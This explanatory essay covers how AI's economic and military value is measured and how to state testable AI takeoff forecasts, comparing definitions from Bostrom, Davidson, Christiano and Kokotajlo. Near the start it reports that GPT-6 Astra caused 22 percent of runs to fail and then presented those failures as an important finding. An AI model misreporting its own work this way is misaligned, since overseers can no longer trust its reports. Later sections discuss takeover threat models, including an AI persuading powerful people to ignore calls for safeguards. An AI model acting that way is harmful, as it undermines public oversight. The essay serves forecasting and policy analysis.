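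In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders scored AI models' work with the checklist they would apply to an employee's, on which 100 percent means that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. Hong et al. warn that this doesn't put them 65 percent of the way to automation, because the items they missed may be the hardest. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

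By November the best average had risen to 82 percent, for Claude Fable 5.2, but Hong reports that none of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, although it was roughly level with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's benchmark index. A month earlier, GPT-6 Astra had been three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index and no better at the work. With so few tasks, some of this mismatch is probably due to chance. Still, a buyer would have learned very little from the index scores about which leading model did better work.

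The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of jobs. Its 240 freelance projects, which clients had paid professionals to complete, include architecture, video and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that an AI submission succeeds only if human judges find it at least as good as the professional's. The best success rate was 2.5 percent in October 2025. Import AI (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 had the best rate by July 2026, at 16.1 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5.

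At the launch, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects but earned only about 1.2 percent of their total value. It earned $1,720, according to Scale AI, which helped to build the index, while the projects were worth more than $140,000 in total. Among the failed submissions, 45.6 percent were not of professional quality and 35.7 percent were incomplete or unusable, with some agents handing in empty folders.

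AI can be worth using before it reaches a professional standard, provided that checking its work is cheap. Suppose a job takes a person eight hours and checking the AI's attempt takes one. If the attempt is acceptable with probability *p*, and the person otherwise does the whole job, then

expected hours = 1 + 8 × (1 − *p*)

This table applies the formula to the two record scores from the Remote Labor Index and to two higher success rates.

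| Chance that the AI's work is acceptable | Expected hours | Change from eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 8.8 | +10% |
| 16.1% | 7.7 | −4% |
| 50% | 5.0 | −38% |
| 80% | 2.6 | −68% |

On these assumptions, a more than sixfold improvement in nine months only moved the AI from wasting a little time to saving a little. The next few improvements of that size would matter far more. The calculation underestimates the AI's benefit when people repair a poor draft instead of starting again, as they often do, and overestimates it when the checker misses a mistake.

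### Does value need decades to arrive?

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that large economic effects will take decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal. They separate four processes. *Invention* produces new AI methods and more capable models. *Innovation* turns those into products for particular jobs. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider process in which use spreads and organisations, laws and habits change to fit it.

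Narayanan and Kapoor argue that invention can be very fast without speeding up product development or adoption. A developer often learns how a product fails only by putting it in front of real users, and this has to happen slowly where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine. Firms then have to reorganise their work, which delayed the gains from electric motors in American factories. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust benchmarks as forecasts of value. A model can pass a bar exam because exams test what is easy to test, which is not most of a lawyer's job.

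Their critics have two good replies. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the blogger Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, points out that people don't wait for their institutions to adopt AI. Doctors, lawyers and programmers began using chatbots at work on their own initiative. The second reply is that AI companies can use AI to speed up their own research without waiting for it to spread through the economy. If that makes models much more capable, slow adoption elsewhere will not hold back invention.

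The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the second reply in *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025). Firms hire people all the time, although new employees are expensive to find and take months to become useful. An AI as able as a good employee would be much easier to bring in, because it could read all of a company's documents in minutes and the company could copy it once it had learned the job. Patel concludes that firms spend little on AI because models still lack important abilities, and that blaming slow diffusion is mostly an excuse.

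Epoch's test removed most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The models had the documents, the accounts and an employer that wanted them to succeed, and they still fell short. That supports Patel's view, at least for these tasks. A task that Epoch dropped from the test also supports it. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch has already partly automated that step in its daily work. But Epoch is a small AI research group with no regulator to satisfy, and a hospital with the same model might take years to automate a similar step.

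Anthropic's quarterly sales grew about twelvefold in a year, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation that adoption itself will be slow. AI sales are still small beside the whole economy. Anthropic's third-quarter sales, multiplied by four, and OpenAI's run rate total about $118 billion, or roughly 0.1 percent of world output. To reach 1 percent, sales would have to grow tenfold. That would take about a year and a half at Anthropic's latest quarterly growth rate of 47 percent, or a little over three years if sales doubled annually. If sales stayed flat, as OpenAI's did over the last two months, they would never reach 1 percent.

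Nobody can yet say which of these rates will last, so the 2026 evidence doesn't establish that large effects need decades, though it does count against the claim that they have already arrived. The survey of executives can't establish why some firms use AI and see no benefit. The tools may not be good enough, or the firms may not have reorganised. A better test would measure how long ordinary firms take to hand over a task that AI can already finish to a professional standard. If most do so within months, as Epoch did, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate is probably much too long.

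### Military value

Armed forces have a strong reason to adopt useful technology quickly, but they rarely publish figures that show its benefit. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, a Palantir system that helps commanders find and choose targets, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war on Iran.

That count of targets struck measures pace, so an empty warehouse, a missile launcher and a target hit by mistake each add one to it. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The count also doesn't show how many targets the same forces would have struck without Maven, or whether the extra strikes shortened the war.

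The Strategic Bombing Survey provided a better model when it asked how many ordinary bombers the atomic bomb had replaced at Hiroshima. The nearest equivalent for Maven comes from exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that an American unit using Maven needed about 20 people to match the targeting work of some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is a real saving in staff, if it holds up in war, but its military value still depends on choosing the right targets.

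## Stating an AI takeoff claim so that it can be tested

An *AI takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability, or a modest effect on the world, to far greater ability or effect. Forecasters who argue about its speed often have different starting points, end points and measures in mind. Nobody can test a takeoff claim unless it specifies all three.

### What the main definitions measure

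The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* classifies AI takeoffs by how long they last. A takeoff starts when an AI system is roughly as able as a human and ends when the system is far more intelligent than all of present-day humanity combined. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy is mainly about an earlier period than Bostrom's. The main metric in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* is the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, to AI that could readily automate all of them. Bostrom's period begins at about that endpoint, so someone could consistently expect Davidson's takeoff to last ten years and Bostrom's to last ten days.

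Christiano measures world output instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast. At 3 percent growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double, so even a slow takeoff requires growth of about 19 percent a year for four years. If output never doubles in a single year, the test is inconclusive.

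Other writers look for a performance jump in AI ability, and call a takeoff discontinuous if there is one and continuous otherwise. Christiano's wording doesn't work well for measures of ability. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from the start of the series, so it doubled within a year before any slower doubling. Under his wording, that steady trend would count as a fast takeoff.

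"Slow" is also a misleading word for a smooth curve. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that a smooth takeoff may reach superintelligence sooner, because weaker AI systems help to build stronger ones. A smooth takeoff can also be short. In one commenter's example, superintelligence needs about three times as much computing power as the first AI that transforms the economy, and developers close that gap in a year just by using more computers. Another commenter recommends stating a start point, an end point and a length, because some people call anything over six months slow and others mean more than ten years.

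### What recent forecasts measure

Most forecasts from 2025 and 2026 are about ability. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach several milestones. The first is an *automated coder*, which could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. A later one is a *superhuman AI researcher*, which could replace the company's human researchers as well. The last is superintelligence, which the group defines as AI whose lead over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30 percent chance that AI would go from automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 60 percent chance that it would take less than three years.

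In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated when the automated coder would arrive from three different trends: METR's time horizon, how much AI speeds up programmers, and the leading AI company's revenue. The three dates were similar, which the group found somewhat encouraging. This agreement only modestly supports the estimate, because the same forecasters chose the parameters for all three trends and acknowledged that they may have been subconsciously biased. The group used revenue only to predict ability, so the result is not a forecast of when AI will become valuable.

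*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the dates forward that November. It relied heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast). METR guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, and the forecasters calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

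Other forecasts from 2026 use different end points. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts the share of AI research that machines will do. Christiano gave his odds of superintelligence in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagreed about the likelihood of an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves AI.

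| Forecaster, 2026 | What must happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| METR, February | Machines do 99% of AI research | About 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI can replace all human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, November | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year |
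| Kokotajlo, November | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Erdil's two forecasts show why the end point matters. He could be right that full automation is well over a decade away even if an intelligence explosion happens by 2029. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several other end points people have in mind, including the first large effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and a visible takeover. None of the forecasts in the table uses Christiano's own measure, world output. The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues and by Christiano assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

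### A two-part economy

Smooth growth in AI can produce either result on Christiano's test. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. Suppose AI starts at 1 percent of output and grows by a factor of *g* each year, while the rest grows by 3 percent. Total output after *t* years is

*Y* = 0.01 × *g*<sup>*t*</sup> + 0.99 × 1.03<sup>*t*</sup>

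The first one-year doubling starts when output a year later will be exactly twice *Y*. Solving for that moment gives

start of one-year doubling = ln(0.99 × 0.97 ÷ (0.01 × (*g* − 2))) ÷ ln(*g* ÷ 1.03)

where 0.97 is 2 − 1.03. The same steps for a four-year interval give

end of four-year doubling = 4 + ln(0.99 × 0.874 ÷ (0.01 × (*g*<sup>4</sup> − 2))) ÷ ln(*g* ÷ 1.03)

where 0.874 is 2 − 1.03<sup>4</sup>.

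| AI output each year | First four-year doubling ends | First one-year doubling starts | AI's share of output when the one-year doubling starts | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | Year 4.1 | Year 4.3 | 49% | Slow |
| Quadruples | Year 3.2 | Year 2.9 | 33% | Fast |

Neither path contains a jump. When AI output triples each year, the whole economy grows by 5, 9, 19, 42 and 86 percent in the first five years. When AI output quadruples each year, the economy grows by 6, 14, 42 and 113 percent in the first four.

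The dividing line is growth of about 3.2-fold a year. AI's initial share of output doesn't affect the result, because a smaller share delays both doublings equally. If AI output triples each year but starts at 0.1 percent of the economy, both doublings come about two years later.

The result for quadrupling depends on a strict reading, in which the four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling starts. Only the strict reading is useful, because a looser one, requiring only that the four-year doubling end before the one-year doubling ends, would count every takeoff in an already growing economy as slow. An economy that grows for three years and then doubles in the fourth has more than doubled over the four years.

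Christiano replied to the post with a similar calculation and put the boundary at about threefold growth. He gave a fast takeoff a 40 to 50 percent chance, mostly in cases close to the boundary. He expects several things to slow takeoff down. For example, people and AI systems often produce more together than separately, and factories and computers take time to build. But companies might use most of their AI for AI research, which would speed up progress before the wider economy benefited much. Because so much of the probability is near the boundary, the two doubling dates are more informative than the label "fast" or "slow".

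### Could danger come before growth?

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that world output is a poor guide to the danger from AI. He cares most about the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. More capable AI could cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but he sees no strong reason to expect them together, since they might require different AI abilities and appear after different delays.

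The point of no return could come before world economic growth speeds up, because new AI abilities tend to be expensive at first. AI would have to do many jobs more cheaply than people to speed up growth. But a single system that costs a million dollars a day might be enough to become the power behind a political faction. That is $365 million a year, or about 0.0003 percent of world output, too little to notice in the growth figures.

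Economic growth also requires new products and factories, while politics and war can move faster. An AI system might not need to fight if it could persuade powerful people to ignore calls for more safeguards. In a cold war, governments might keep their best AI off the market.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this comparison. The expansion took about two centuries, so it is weak evidence about which of two effects of AI would come first if both came within a few years.

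He also describes two imaginary cases in which output is misleading. In one, a government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It soon outmanoeuvres its opponents, but is too expensive to transform the economy, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This counts as slow by Christiano's test, although the danger came quickly. In the other, useful AI systems give people years of warning, but take so long to spread that growth leaps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent.

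Output figures can also understate technological progress. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* suggests that governments may keep AI from transforming industries such as housing and medicine, however capable it becomes. The way statisticians measure output matters too. Suppose half of a fixed basket of goods becomes ten times cheaper to produce and the other half doesn't change. The basket now costs 55 percent as much, so the same resources buy about 1.8 times as many baskets. If the first half became 10,000 times cheaper instead, they would still buy only about twice as many.

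Christiano argues for measuring takeoff by output because weaker systems will come first and companies will sell them. Before anyone has AI that can double world output in a year, someone should have AI that can raise it by 50 percent, and he originally expected years to pass between the two. He also finds it easy to list uses of AI that would be worth trillions of dollars and don't require superintelligence. Kokotajlo replies that AI might have to take over something like 30 percent of human tasks to speed up growth, and that those tasks could already include the ones needed for a point of no return.

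Christiano and Kokotajlo disagree partly about which tasks AI will master first, so evidence can help settle the question. Christiano thinks a slow takeoff is very likely if AI revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars before AI becomes transformative. Revenue in the trillions while AI still trailed experts at research, persuasion and military planning would support his view. Fast progress in those skills while sales stalled, or while companies kept their best systems to themselves, would support Kokotajlo's.

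The evidence from 2026 slightly favours Kokotajlo. When METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up, OpenAI's revenue was flat and both companies' sales were far below trillions of dollars. But Anthropic's sales were still growing fast, and two months of flat revenue at OpenAI are weak evidence.

Christiano's recent forecast also fits poorly with a slow takeoff. If superintelligence arrived by November 2027 and world output began its first one-year doubling then, the takeoff would count as slow only if output had already doubled over a four-year period starting by November 2023. The world economy grew by roughly 3 percent a year in the first three of those years, so it would have to grow by about 83 percent in the fourth. The takeoff could still count as slow under his test if the economy took several more years to respond, but by then the most dangerous period might be over.

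### How to rewrite a claim

A vague takeoff claim can usually be made testable in five steps:

1. **Name the measure.** Decide whether the claim is about a first demonstration, a performance jump or value. If it is about the time between two events, define both.
2. **Choose a metric.** Say who will collect the figures and, if the result depends on judgement, who will judge.
3. **State the baseline trend.** Give the data and the curve, and work out what they predict for the period in question.
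4. **Set a threshold.** If the claim is that progress will be unusual, the threshold has to be well beyond what the baseline predicts.
5. **Fix the time window.** Use calendar dates, because "soon" and "within a decade" can move.

The author should also state a probability and any conditions, such as no deliberate slowdown. If possible, the person who made the original claim should confirm that the new version still means what they intended.

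The scenario *AI 2027* shows how useful concrete predictions can be. Its authors included dated, numerical predictions, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, later compared them with events. They found that quantitative progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At a constant pace, the new date for an event is

new date = scenario's start date + (time from start to event ÷ pace)

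The scenario begins in April 2025 and goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 percent of that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But the 65 percent figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging them individually instead of by category gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. A forecaster should therefore also choose the scoring method in advance.

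### Three claims rewritten

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed "that of the Industrial Revolution". The table gives testable versions of this claim and two of the November 2026 forecasts. The metrics and thresholds are suggestions, not the forecasters' own.

| | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Lifland and colleagues | Christiano |
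|---|---|---|---|
| Original claim | Greater impact than the Industrial Revolution | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | About a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year |
| Measure | Value | First demonstration | First demonstration |
| Metric | World output per worker, after inflation | Progress by AI alone, compared with top human researchers without AI, on equal computing budgets | Share of comparisons in which expert judges prefer AI's work to a top specialist's |
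| Baseline | Trend from 2015 to 2024 | Self-reported speed-ups, which reach the milestone in mid-2028 | Remote Labor Index: 2.5% in October 2025, 16.1% in July 2026 |
| Threshold | Twice the level the trend predicts | AI alone makes at least as much progress | 95%, across a wide range of occupations |
| Window | By April 2035 | During 2027 | By 16 November 2027 |
| Probability | Not stated | Over 50% | About 33% |

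The threshold for the *AI 2027* claim comes from Crafts's growth rates, which imply that British output per worker roughly doubled between 1780 and 1873. To match that by 2035, output per worker would have to grow about 7 percentage points a year faster than its trend for ten years, or about 10 points faster if the gains began only in 2028. Kokotajlo might reject this version of the claim, since he distrusts output as a measure. If he meant that people would lose control of the future, the claim would have to define that loss of control instead.

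Lifland and colleagues count AI researchers as superhuman roughly when a company would rather have only them than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. No company is likely to face that choice, but a trial could compare the two teams using equal computing budgets, although a short trial could miss skills that matter only in long projects. The forecast is also conditional on there being no "substantial" slowdown, which needs a numerical threshold, such as a total delay of three months. Otherwise, they could blame any slowdown for a missed forecast.

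The choice of baseline affects how surprising success would be. The trend in self-reported speed-ups reaches the milestone in mid-2028, but the extrapolated trend in AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments reaches it between July and September 2027. A superhuman researcher in autumn 2027 would be early by the first trend but roughly on time by the second, so its arrival alone would not establish a performance jump.

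Christiano described AI "much better than humans at almost everything", which people would have very little chance of controlling. The rewritten claim covers only the first part, because nobody could safely test the second. As a baseline, the logistic curve Griliches used, fitted to the Remote Labor Index with a ceiling of 100 percent, reaches 95 percent in about spring 2028. This estimate is very rough because it rests on two data points, and the index measures only whether AI's work is at least as good as an ordinary professional's. Christiano's forecast therefore gives a one-in-three chance that AI will meet a higher standard than the index's several months before this trend reaches 95 percent.

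A single outcome can't prove a one-in-three forecast right or wrong, but it can be scored. A common penalty is

(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose Erdil gives 20 percent and Kokotajlo 50 percent for the same event. If it doesn't happen, the penalties are 0.04 and 0.25. If it does, they are 0.64 and 0.25. One event says little about whose judgement is better, so both should also forecast several earlier results, such as next year's time horizon and revenue.

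### Matching the measure to the decision

Governments planning for an emergency need to know how much warning they will get. A commenter on the post about "slow" takeoff suggests measuring the time between when senior officials become aware of the prospect of superhuman AI and when AI systems could take over if they tried. This period depends on politics as well as technology, since officials who pay attention earlier have more time to act. World output is a poor warning sign because a government that waited for growth to accelerate might already be past Kokotajlo's point of no return.

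For safety research, the amount of work people can do may matter more than the number of days. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes measuring how much progress researchers could make on aligning AI between human-level AI and superintelligence. If automation made every researcher 100 times as productive, they could do more than a year's work at today's pace in four days. A commenter objects that nobody knows how much work alignment will take, so this measure can't establish that there will be enough time. Someone testing a particular model has the narrower question of how far its abilities exceed those of the last model that passed the tests. For this, the company's internal dates matter more than its release dates.

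Labour policy depends on when AI's economic value arrives, and especially on how much work employers hand over to AI. Davidson's 20 percent threshold would give too early a date, because it counts tasks AI could do even if no employer uses it for them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI diffuses slowly, the date could be decades too early. Governments also need employment and pay figures for each occupation, since total output can rise while some workers lose their jobs.

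The military balance depends on one country's lead over its rivals and on how many useful systems it has in service. The United States had a four-year lead in atomic weapons but few bombs for much of that time. An AI lead could be even less secure, because a rival might steal the AI. Christiano told Patel that the leading companies' security is too weak to prevent the theft of very powerful systems or the methods for building them. After such a theft, a country that had been a year ahead on a capability index could lose that lead within days, and its remaining advantage would be the number of computers it has to run the AI.
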